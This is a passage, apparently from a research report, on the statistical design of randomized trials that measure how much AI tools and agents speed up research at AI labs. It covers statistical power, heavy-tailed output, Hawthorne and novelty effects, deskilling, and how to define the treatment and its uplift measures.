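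Encouragement works through training or reminders, as in the Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture. The lab offers these to a random group and uses the complier formula to estimate the effect on people who changed their behavior. This was practical when many developers had never tried Copilot. If 92% of researchers already use AI and encouragement raises this to 95%, a complier effect of 0.60 makes the groups differ by only 0.018, or less than 2% of output, which the lab would not detect. It would do better to encourage a practice that is still uncommon, such as having agents run experiments overnight. The training must also not improve people's work in other ways, or those improvements will be counted as effects of AI.

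A lab can study outages of its AI tools without withholding the tools from anyone. But outages often affect everyone at once, so the lab can only compare those days with other days, and outages may be more common when demand is high. People also catch up afterward. If a lab usually merges 100 code changes a day, merges 80 on the day of an outage and 115 the next day, it lost 20% of the first day's work but only 2.5% over the two days. An outage of a few hours also doesn't show what would happen if researchers had to replan a project without AI. The lab could get cleaner evidence by scheduling the outages itself, cutting off a few randomly chosen teams for an afternoon and comparing their output with other teams' over the whole week.

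## Statistical power with few teams and very unequal results

Even if everyone accepts their assignment, a trial can be too small to detect the effect of AI tools. The risk is greatest when a lab randomizes teams, because it has few teams and some will produce far more than others with or without AI.

### The smallest effect a trial would usually find

The hypothetical lab gives AI to 15 teams, withholds it from the other 15, and compares the average logarithm of their output. Assume that log output has a standard deviation of 1.0 across teams, so that about two thirds of them produce between 0.37 and 2.7 times as much as the median team. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, is:

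standard error = 1.0 × √(1/15 + 1/15) = 0.365

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.365, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.365 = 1.02 on the log scale. AI would therefore have to multiply a team's output by e^1.02, or about 2.8 (the match with the earlier 2.8 is a coincidence), for the lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

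Adjusting for each team's output before the trial makes the comparison much more precise. If past output predicts half the variance, the remaining standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.71. The standard error then falls to 0.258, and the minimum detectable effect falls to about a factor of 2.1.

The table applies this to three speedups from earlier sections. It uses Redwood's formula with fixed compute quotas, under which a team's output rises by less than its effective labor.

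| Serial labor acceleration | Team's output | Chance of a significant result | Same, adjusting for past output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.27 times | 10% | 15% |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 times | 28% | 50% |
| 5.3 (doubles overall progress, by Redwood's formula) | 2.5 times | 71% | 94% |

If Redwood's guess is right, the unadjusted trial would miss the effect nine times out of ten. An estimated effect must be at least 2.05 times to be significant, so a lab that reported only significant results would greatly exaggerate a true effect of 1.27 times. Kelly and colleagues warn about this problem, known as the winner's curse.

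A trial this imprecise can still rule out a very large effect. If it found no difference in output between the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their output would run from 0.49 to 2.05. That would exclude the 2.5-fold rise in output that, by Redwood's numbers, is needed to double overall progress.

For new claims about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, and a sample large enough to meet it. At that threshold, the minimum detectable effect would rise to a multiplier of 3.8, or 2.6 after adjusting for past output. They also note that testing whether an effect differs between subgroups takes about four times the sample. If half the lab's teams are senior and half junior, the trial would usually detect a difference only if AI's multiplier were over four times as large for one kind of team as for the other, even after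 adjusting for past output.

### More people or more teams

The lab has 240 researchers, so it may be tempted to think it has 240 results. But teammates share projects, managers and luck. If a team's result is the average of its members' results, its variance is:

variance of a team's result = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Here σ² is the variance between individuals, ρ is the correlation between teammates and m is team size. Adding people to existing teams shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling every team from 8 to 16 people lowers the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 times to 2.6 times, and it would still be about 2.5 times with very large teams. Putting the same 240 new people into 30 new teams would lower it to 2.1 times.

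An analysis that ignores the correlation between teammates' results will produce too many false positives. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) explains that it understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation. Clustering increases the required sample by the same factor. For teams of eight with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, and a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of about 27%. The lab can check for this before the trial by repeatedly assigning a fake treatment to random teams in last year's records and counting how often the analysis shows a significant effect.

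### When a few teams produce most of the progress

The assumed spread already makes output quite unequal. If log output follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.0, the top tenth of teams produce 39% of the total. Research may be more unequal than that. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of extreme inequality, the chance that a team's output exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a smaller α means a heavier tail:

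share of the top tenth = 0.1^(1 − 1/α)

The share is 46% if α is 1.5 and 74% if α is 1.15. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the usual power calculation does not work for average output.

Evidence of tails this heavy comes from a different kind of innovation. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging almost 20 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change was close to zero and the standard deviation was 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. The paper estimated a tail coefficient, which corresponds to α, of 1.15. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter post, quotes a later version of the paper as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's gains.

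Bing is a mature product, and the data describe single ideas rather than teams. Faulty experiments can also produce false outliers, although Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments that showed signs of problems. But an AI lab also improves its training recipe by testing many separate changes, so a similar pattern is plausible there.

Suppose a lottery assigns 30 teams to work with or without AI. An ordinary team produces 10 units without AI and 15 with it. One team also makes a breakthrough worth 300 units, for reasons unrelated to AI. Chance determines which group's output includes those 300 units.

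| AI's estimated effect, measured by | Breakthrough in treatment group | Breakthrough in control group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output | 3.4 times | 0.51 times |
| Mean of log output | 1.83 times | 1.20 times |
| Median output | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Trimmed mean (without each group's best and worst team) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

Judging by the means, AI either more than triples output or halves it. Adding teams reduces this uncertainty slowly. Halving the error of a mean normally takes four times as many teams, but it takes eight times as many if α is 1.5 and about 200 times as many if α is 1.15. The lab also can't rely on the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) notes that the bootstrap is not consistent when the variance is infinite, so it can give the wrong answer even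 with unlimited data.

Azevedo and colleagues conclude that when α is below 3, a company should run many small experiments instead of a few large ones, since even a small test will reveal a huge success. This is good advice for choosing among ideas, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to measure the effect of a single treatment, AI access.

### What logs, medians and ranks leave out

The other measures in the table are more stable because they give the breakthrough less weight, and logs work particularly well. If output follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1/α, which is only 0.87 even when α is 1.15. Although the mean would be nearly useless in the trial on 30 teams, using logs of the same data would give a minimum detectable effect of about 2.4 times.

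The drawback of these measures is that they can move differently from total output, which the lab's progress depends on. In a lab with ten teams, one might produce 100 units and the other nine 1 each. If AI adds 10% to the most productive team's output and doubles everyone else's, the mean of the logs shows a gain of 88%, but total output rises by only 17%. The two agree if AI multiplies every team's output by the same factor, which a trial of 30 teams can't verify. The log of zero is also undefined, so a team that produced nothing can't be included, and the usual fix, adding 1 to every result, makes the answer depend on the units.

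Medians and trimmed means exclude the tail. If AI did nothing for ordinary work but doubled a team's chance of making a breakthrough during the trial, from 1 in 30 to 2 in 30, expected output would rise by about half, while the typical team's output would stay the same. Counting breakthroughs wouldn't help much either. With 15 teams in each group, the treatment group would make more breakthroughs than the control group in slightly less than half of such trials, because ties are common.

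A rank test measures only how often teams with AI outperform teams without it. In the example with the 300-unit breakthrough, they do so in 100% of pairings if the breakthrough is in the treatment group and in 93% if it is in the control group, so the test would correctly detect an effect either way. But *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) points out that people making decisions usually need to know how large an effect is, which a rank test doesn't measure.

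A lab should probably make log output its main measure, since that at least estimates a speedup, and report the total and the largest results alongside it. It has to commit to this before the trial so that it can't later pick whichever row of the table it likes best.

### Significance with a handful of units

The formulas above also assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is doubtful with few teams. A permutation test avoids that assumption by reshuffling the lottery on paper, as in the staggered rollout. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), such tests are valid even with a single treated unit.

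As with the lab's six clusters of teams, the number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can get. If the lab randomizes G units and treats half, there are G! / ((G/2)!)² assignments. At least two of them give a result as extreme as the real one: the real assignment and the one that swaps the treated and untreated units.

| Units randomized | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
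|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 155 million | Almost 0 |

A comparison of two units, as in Project Fetch, can never give a significant result. Ten separate compute pools would let a lab measure the effect of a full rollout. With ten pools, the result could reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but not the 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend, however much AI helped.

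Narrower questions leave even fewer possible assignments. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) gives an example with eight US states that has 56 possible assignments for estimating a policy's overall effect, but only 14 for its effect in one state and 7 for its effect in that state in the early period. A lab would have the same difficulty if it asked how much the newest model helped one team in the first month.

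Many researchers instead use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within teams. This method estimates noise from how far each team's results fall from the regression's predictions. With only one treated team, the regression fits that team's average exactly, so any good or bad luck that affected the whole team isn't counted as noise. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

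They also say that no number of clusters is always enough. In very favorable cases 20 can be adequate, but in bad ones 200 are too few. In one simulation with 201 clusters, one of which contained half the data, tests meant to give 5% false positives gave nearly 50%. A lab with 15 equal-sized teams in each group is in a fairly good position. Its position would be much worse if it gave AI to only three teams, or if one team were as large as all the others combined.

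MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely using the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new data by randomly flipping the sign of each cluster's errors. With few treated clusters, however, it tends to miss real effects. *Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that with few clusters, the bootstrap's known guarantees require the clusters to be quite similar. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, offers a test that performs well with three treated and three untreated clusters, but it is meant for large clusters, and a team of eight is too small. A lab that assigned its teams at random can simply use the permutation test.

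### What one trial predicts about the next

Even a valid confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. The interval for the slowdown in METR's first trial, from 2% to 39%, reflects only the noise in that trial's tasks. It doesn't account for how the true effect might differ in a similar trial with other developers, projects or tools.

A later reanalysis allowed for variation in the effect between trials. A single trial can't reveal how large that variation is, so the analyst estimated it from collections of medical and economic trials. Assuming that much variation, the 95% interval for the effect in repeated trials ran from 55% less time to 193% more. The probability that AI slows developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. With only a vague assumption about the variation, the interval widened to run from roughly eight times faster to eight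 times slower.

The width of these intervals comes almost entirely from the borrowed trials, and nobody knows whether AI tools vary as much as drugs or economic programs do. The analyst suspects they vary more. Still, this kind of borrowing is established practice in medicine. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes ready-made estimates of the variation between trials, drawn from a large medical database, for use when other evidence is extremely sparse.

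A lab that wants to know how AI affected its own teams last quarter can use the narrow interval. For outsiders who want to apply the result to another developer, or to next year's model, the wide interval better reflects the uncertainty.

### Getting more precision from the same lab

The most effective remedy is a crossover, in which each team works with AI in some months and without it in others, in random order. This removes lasting differences between teams from the comparison. If the standard deviation of 1.0 describes one month's output, and half the variance comes from such differences, the minimum detectable effect in a six-month trial is about 2.2 times with fixed groups and about 1.34 times if every team spends three of the months with AI. The lower figure is enough to detect Kwa's central estimate easily, but not Redwood's guess. The calculation assumes that luck in one month is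 unrelated to luck in the next and that nothing carries over from months with AI to months without it. A crossover also requires an outcome that responds within a month, which rules out most breakthroughs.

Combining many small outcomes, such as experiments completed, bugs fixed and time to a first result, also reduces noise. Averaging ten measures with a correlation of 0.3 would lower the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 times to about 1.9 times. Testing the outcomes separately would be a mistake, because 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing one main outcome, or one weighted combination, in advance.

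Small outcomes may not be the ones that matter. Bing's engineers consider long-term user engagement more important than the success of individual searches, but according to Azevedo and colleagues, they base most decisions on short-term measures because changes in engagement are hard to detect. A lab that counted completed experiments to measure research progress would make the same compromise.

Several labs could pool their trials. Five labs with 30 teams each would have a minimum detectable effect of about 1.6 times if AI had the same effect at every lab. If the true log effect varied between labs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the minimum would be about 1.8 times, and adding teams at those five labs could not bring it below about 1.5 times. Competitors are unlikely to share their teams' records, but pooling requires only each lab's estimate and standard error, provided the labs all measure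 the same outcome.

Bayesian estimates combine a trial's result with prior beliefs. Suppose the trial with a standard error of 0.365 finds that AI triples output. A reader who expected AI to multiply output by about 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, would revise that estimate to about 2.2. A skeptic who expected 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would revise it to about 1.4.

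These calculations assume that beliefs about the effect follow a bell curve, which pulls every estimate toward the expected value by the same proportion. If rare, huge effects are plausible, weak results deserve more skepticism and very strong ones less. A company that has run many experiments can use its own records to estimate how skeptical to be. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods for doing this. A lab that has run only one or two trials of AI access has no such records, so its readers must supply their own expectations. More precise data would bring their estimates closer together. If the six-month crossover had found the same tripling, the two readers' estimates would be about 2.9 and 2.4 times.

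## Novelty, learning and expectations when nobody can be blinded

A larger trial reduces chance errors, but the groups may still differ because people know which one they are in. Drug trials prevent this by blinding, in which the control group gets a pill that patients can't tell from the drug. AI labs can't do the same, because a researcher given a fake coding agent would notice as soon as it failed to write any code. Kelly and colleagues recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features turned off. This avoids counting the benefits of a better layout as benefits of AI, but participants still know whether they have AI.

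### Effort under observation

People may work more or less hard because they are in a trial. Suppose researchers without AI normally produce 100 units and AI raises this to 120, a gain of 20%. The table shows what the lab would measure if changes in effort also raised or lowered output by 5%.

| Change in effort | With AI | Without AI | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 20% |
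| Both groups work harder | 126 | 105 | 20% |
| Only the treatment group works harder | 126 | 100 | 26% |
| Only the control group works harder | 120 | 105 | 14% |
| The control group is discouraged | 120 | 95 | 26% |

Researchers in the control group might work harder to prove that they don't need AI, or lose heart because their colleagues have something better. If the trial makes both groups work harder by the same amount, the comparison between them is still right, but a comparison with the months before the trial would credit AI with the effect of the extra effort. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) describe a possible case in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*. They had tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups, while public health data indicated a decrease.

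The Hawthorne effect, a change in behavior caused by being studied, is named after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago where researchers varied the lighting between 1924 and 1927. In the popular account, output rose after every change, even when the room got darker. Nobody had formally analyzed the data, which most experts thought no longer existed, until Levitt and List found them in two archives for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2009).

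Output rose just as much on Mondays without a lighting change as on Mondays with one. When the experiments paused for the summer, output also fell in rooms that were no longer part of them. Output was 3% to 4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, but this difference disappeared when Levitt and List controlled more tightly for room and month. They found only weak evidence of a subtler effect, with workers responding slightly more to artificial light, which the experimenters controlled, than to daylight.

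*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure how being studied affects people's behavior, all but one from health research. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, being studied raised the odds of the behavior by about 17%, but in the five randomized trials among them the increase was only 6% and not statistically significant. The studies differed so much that a lab can't use either figure to correct its own results.

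A lab can reduce the problem by using records it already keeps, such as code changes and experiment logs, so that joining the trial brings little new scrutiny. It should also log working time. If the treatment group works 44 hours a week and the control group 40, the treatment group could produce 10% more at the same hourly output. The lab would still have to judge whether people worked longer because of the trial or because AI made the work more enjoyable.

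### Belief in the tool

Believing that a tool works can change how well people perform with it, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. Several experiments have tested for this using sham AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave word puzzles to 469 people across two experiments. People who believed that an AI was supporting them expected to do better, and those with higher expectations solved more puzzles. But people who are good at puzzles also have reason to expect a high score, so the correlation doesn't show that belief helped.

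In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. They did somewhat better when they thought an AI was adjusting the task, even if they had read that the AI would make them worse. But in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 participants expected to do better with a supposedly AI-enhanced computer mouse, and their speed and accuracy didn't change.

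In tasks this simple, belief can do little except make people try harder or pay closer attention. A researcher who believes in an AI agent will also give it more work, which can help or hurt depending on how good the agent is at that work. Becker and colleagues found that developers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so high expectations don't always inflate the measured effect.

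Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers can treat such behavior either as a distortion to remove or as part of how people really use AI. A lab that wants to know what caused its speedup should count giving more work to agents as an effect of AI, whatever the motive. It should not count extra effort to impress the people running the trial, because that effort will probably stop when the trial ends.

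### Why a short trial and a long one can disagree

Some effects of a new tool fade quickly, while others take months to appear. Open-source projects that adopted Cursor lost their early surge in output within two months. But researchers need time to learn what they can delegate, and a lab may have to rewrite its tests and documentation before agents can work unattended. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably gain little from AI at first, but might succeed with it after six months of learning.

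The invented figures below show how two tools might change the treatment group's weekly output relative to the control group's. People are enthusiastic about the chat tool at first, but the code it writes later becomes a burden. The agent tool is hard to learn but eventually useful.

| Weeks | Chat tool | Agent tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +12% | −15% |
| 5–8 | 0% | 0% |
| 9–26 | −5% | +20% |
| Average over 26 weeks | −1.6% | +11.5% |

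In a four-week trial, the chat tool would appear to help and the agent tool would appear to hurt. In a six-month trial, both results would be reversed. The group using the agent tool loses a total of 60% of a normal week's output over the first four weeks and needs three weeks at +20% to make up the loss, so the tool would appear to hurt in any trial shorter than 11 weeks. The chat tool would appear to help in any trial of up to 17 weeks.

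The six-month average of 11.5% doesn't show the lasting effect either, because the agent tool is adding 20% by the end. A lab should therefore report the effect month by month. But the lab may never reach the lasting effect if it keeps changing its tools. If it replaced the agent tool every 13 weeks and people had to start learning again each time, the average gain would be only about 3%, though much of what people learn from one model probably carries over to the next.

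### What customer-service workers learned

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, tracked this kind of learning among 5,172 customer-support workers, 1,636 of whom got an AI assistant. A business software company introduced the assistant in stages, mostly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. During customer chats, it suggested replies that workers could ignore. Managers decided who got it and when, so the comparison wasn't randomized. The assistant increased the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 15% on average.

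Most of the gain appeared in the first month, and it grew slightly in the second before holding steady. The assistant worked inside the chats that people were already having, so they had little to reorganize. A lab whose researchers hand whole experiments to agents should expect a longer adjustment.

Newer workers gained the most. Those who had the assistant from the start were resolving about 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear gain in issues resolved per hour among workers with more than a year in the job.

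They also looked at what happened when the assistant broke down. During an outage, workers who had used it for only a month handled chats not much faster than they had before getting it. After three months of use, they were faster than before even during an outage, which suggests that they had learned from it. This improvement appeared among workers who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, but not among those who often ignored them. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the evidence is fairly weak.

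If people learn from AI, a crossover trial will understate its effect. Suppose a team produces 100 units a month before it has AI, 130 with AI, and 110 after AI is taken away, because it still uses some of what it learned. Comparing the last two figures gives a gain of 18% instead of 30%.

### Controls who are out of practice

Long use of AI can also make people worse at working without it. Suppose a researcher produced 100 units a month before AI tools existed and now produces 200 with them, but only 80 if the lab takes them away. Comparing her current output with and without the tools gives a ratio of 2.5, which correctly measures what the lab would lose if the tools disappeared tomorrow. But that ratio overstates how much AI has sped up research since before the tools existed, because she has only doubled her original output.

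The error may shrink during the trial. If control researchers return to 100 units after two months, the measured effect falls from 2.5 to 2, which looks the same as enthusiasm for a new tool wearing off. The lab can try to distinguish the two by checking whether the control group's output rose or the treatment group's fell, though other changes, such as in experiment compute, could obscure the answer.

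Anthropic ran a randomized trial to test whether AI keeps people from learning a new skill. The 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, regularly used Python but didn't know Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to code two features using Trio. The treatment group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, while the control group worked by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

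The treatment group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group, who worked by hand, had encountered more errors during the task, and Anthropic thinks fixing them was probably good practice. The treatment group finished about two minutes faster, but that difference wasn't significant.

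How people used the assistant may matter a lot. Four participants who had it write all the code took an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the difference in scores may reflect differences between the participants more than how they used the assistant.

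The trial doesn't show that experienced people lose skills they already have, and a quiz minutes after the task is weak evidence about lasting knowledge. But researchers at an AI lab constantly take up new methods. If they learned last year's methods by delegating the work to AI, those in the control group of a trial at the lab would have to maintain code they never fully understood, and the time they lost would look like a benefit of AI.

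### What a lab can do about it

One remedy is a run-in period, in which people work under their assigned conditions for some weeks before the results count. This gives enthusiasm time to fade in the treatment group and lets the control group get used to working without AI. With an eight-week run-in, the trial of the agent tool would measure its lasting gain of 20%. The lab should still publish the early results, because the time people spend adjusting to the tool reduces its overall benefit.

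Graders can be blind even if the researchers aren't. Kelly and colleagues recommend using graders with no other role in the study, removing identifying information, shuffling the order of the work and checking that graders agree. AI-written code and text may still be recognizable, so the lab should ask graders to guess which group produced each result. If half the results come from each group and graders guess right 80% of the time, they weren't really blind. Blind grading also can't correct for effort, because extra care makes the work itself better.

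The lab can ask researchers how much they expect AI to help them before randomly assigning them to groups. If the measured effect is larger among researchers who expected more help, their expectations may have contributed, but they may also know that AI suits their work. Randomizing expectations could in principle separate these explanations, for example by giving half the treatment group a discouraging description of the model. But Kloft and colleagues' results suggest that such a description might barely change what people expect.

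A lab can blind its researchers if everyone has AI and only the model varies. It can put an old and a new version behind the same interface, under the same name, and randomly choose which one each researcher gets. Both versions must stay fixed during the trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A developer testing its own models can prevent this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found no study that varied the model generation while holding developers' experience and task complexity constant. A blinded trial inside a lab could make that comparison.

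Researchers may recognize the new model by its speed or writing style. The lab could slow down the faster model to preserve the blinding, but that would remove a real advantage. Swapping models also measures only the difference between versions, not the whole effect of AI.

Blinding can also hide part of what the new model adds. If the new model can run a week-long experiment that the old one couldn't, a researcher who doesn't know she has it may never ask it to. To measure the effect of knowing, the lab could tell a random half of the researchers which model they have. If researchers with the new model are 1.30 times as productive as those with the old one when both groups know which they have, and 1.15 times when neither does, knowing accounts for a factor of about 1.13. That factor combines better choices about what to delegate with enthusiasm for the new model and disappointment at getting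 the old one. The trial would have to run for months to show how much of it lasts.

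## Defining the treatment when AI agents run the research

A trial's estimate of "the effect of AI" assumes that the treatment is one well-defined thing, like a pill with a fixed dose. When a lab swaps one model for another behind the same interface, only the model changes. But the assumption can fail badly when a lab gives a team agents that can plan and run experiments, because the treatment then includes a model, the software that lets it use tools and start other agents, a computing budget, permission to do some things without asking, and a certain amount of human supervision.

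### Two treated teams

Suppose the hypothetical lab gives its newest model to two teams and leaves a third with last year's.

| | Treated team A | Treated team B | Control team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Newest | Newest | Last year's |
| Software | Chat window in the code editor | Agents start other agents and share results | Chat window in the code editor |
| Budget per person per day | $20 | $7,000 | $10 |
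| Permissions | A person approves every command | Agents may launch experiments overnight | A person approves every command |
| Supervision | People read every line | People check results once a day | People read every line |
| Experiments per month | 11 | 30 | 10 |

Team A works almost exactly like the control team. The two treated teams average 20.5 experiments, so the lab would report that AI doubles output, although it doubled neither team's output.

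AI use can vary widely among researchers at the same developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, while the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. In dollars, the median researcher was much closer to someone who used no AI than to the heavy users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

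The software around a model can also matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had a group of agents look for ways to train sycophancy out of a small model, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed. That share fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without a forum where the agents could read one another's results, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without an initial literature review. Each condition was run only once, and the two starting figures differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect, so these results are only suggestive.

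The bundle also changes during a trial. Median use of OpenAI's coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The treatment would have changed over the course of a trial that ran between those dates.

A lab can define the treatment as access to the agents and let people use them however they like. The result then describes the effect of access in that lab during those months, but it may not apply to a lab with different habits. Alternatively, the lab can write down a fixed bundle and hold teams to it. This gives a clearer answer, but about a way of working that may be out of use a few months later. In both cases, the lab should publish the budget, the amount people used, and the agents' permissions. Chan and colleagues already propose that companies keep a list of what AI systems may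 do with and without human approval.

To find out which part of the bundle matters, the lab can randomize the parts separately. Suppose teams complete 10 experiments with the old model, 11 with the new model, 12 with the old model and permission to run experiments overnight, and 18 with the new model and that permission. The new model adds 1 experiment when people have to approve everything and 6 when it can run experiments overnight, so the lab can't report a single effect of the model. Splitting the lab's 30 teams among four combinations would also leave only seven or eight teams in each group, so the estimates would be very noisy.

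### Four meanings of uplift

People who agree on the treatment may still disagree about what it is supposed to improve. Redwood Research distinguishes four measures that are often lumped together as productivity gains. Serial labor acceleration, which the calculations so far have used, is how many times faster a staff without AI would have to work to match the staff with it. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the staff without AI would have to be, if newcomers were as skilled and well informed as current employees. Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The fourth measure is the share of work that AI does.

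The same lab can score very differently on these measures. Suppose its researchers spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on other work, both before and after they get AI, and that AI makes them eight times as fast at coding. Assume, as Kwa does in his main model, that the value of their work is the square root of the product of their coding output and their other output.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
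|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | 2.8 times | The value of the work rises by √8 |
| Current work acceleration | 4.5 times | By hand, the week would take 160 + 20 = 180 hours instead of 40 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | 8 times | Assumes that quadrupling the staff is only as good as doubling everyone's speed |
| Share of code written by AI | 95% | Counted from the lab's records |

Parallel labor acceleration is higher than serial because extra people are worth less than extra speed. Extra people have to coordinate, and they can't speed up a series of experiments that each depend on the one before. The 95% figure is the least informative, though it sounds the most dramatic because it seems to mean that people do only a twentieth of the work. Redwood notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration. By Redwood's formula, with experiment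 compute fixed, this lab's algorithms would improve only about 1.8 times as fast.

Different trials measure different rows of this table. If the lab assigns people a list of today's tasks and randomizes whether they may use AI, it measures current work acceleration. If it lets people choose their own work and grades the value of the results, it comes closer to measuring serial labor acceleration, provided it accounts for compute. To measure parallel labor acceleration, it could compare teams of eight that have AI with teams of sixteen that don't. If both accomplished the same amount, the factor would be 2. This would be expensive, but it may be the most natural comparison for agents that work on their own, since these agents are more like additional staff than faster staff.

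Researchers can measure the share of work done by AI without a control group, but that share isn't the effect of AI on research progress. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization, or about three quarters of all the hours worked. That share doesn't show how much research would have been lost without the agents, because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

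### Why the control group without AI stops making sense

A trial that withholds AI requires tasks that people would do with or without it, and these tasks become rarer as agents do more of the research.

People do many things with agents that they would not otherwise have attempted. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks" when people do them only because AI makes them take so little effort. Kwa gives the example of a METR colleague who redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. METR examined one employee's recent work and found that such tasks made up about 47% of the time it would have taken by hand. In a staff survey at Anthropic, they were 27% of the work done with Claude. If a lab makes its control group do these tasks, AI will appear to save enormous amounts of time on things of little value, but if the control group can skip them, the lab has nothing to compare the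 treatment group's tasks with.

Hours per task also lose their meaning when people run several agents at once. METR tried to address this in an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as working time if the person typed at least one message in it. Each window counted only once, however many agents the person was using. A model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI.

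The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents at a time, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. METR treats the savings as a soft upper limit on the true gain, partly because of Cadillac tasks. The model's time estimates were also typically off by a factor of two or three in a small check. METR suspects that its own trials, in which developers worked on one task at a time, understated how much AI helps people who run many agents.

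This method works only while people are still involved. If a researcher types one instruction in the evening and finds eight hours' worth of work in the morning, she has spent one ten-minute window on it, so the time saving is 48-fold. If another agent gives the instruction, she has spent no time and the ratio is undefined.

Researchers' jobs change too. At OpenAI, people still set priorities and judge results, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports a later OpenAI figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. A researcher who spends her day directing agents has become a supervisor. If a lab puts her in the control group, it takes those agents away and measures how well she does work that is no longer her job.

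A researcher assigned to work without AI may find that the human help she used to rely on is gone. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get their experiments fixed. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. A control group there would lack both AI and the human support that existed before it, so a comparison with that group would overstate how much AI had improved on the old way of working.

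### Four replacement comparisons

A lab can vary how much access people have to AI, who leads a project, how old the agents are, or whether people take part at all, instead of testing what happens without AI.

| What the lab varies | Unit | Outcome | Causal question | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent budget | Researcher or team | Value of work finished by a fixed date | How much does additional agent use add? | Leaves the effect of the first dollar unknown |
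| Who leads a research idea | Idea | Improvement confirmed by an independent rerun | Do agents or people get more out of the same ideas? | Covers only ideas that somebody has already written down |
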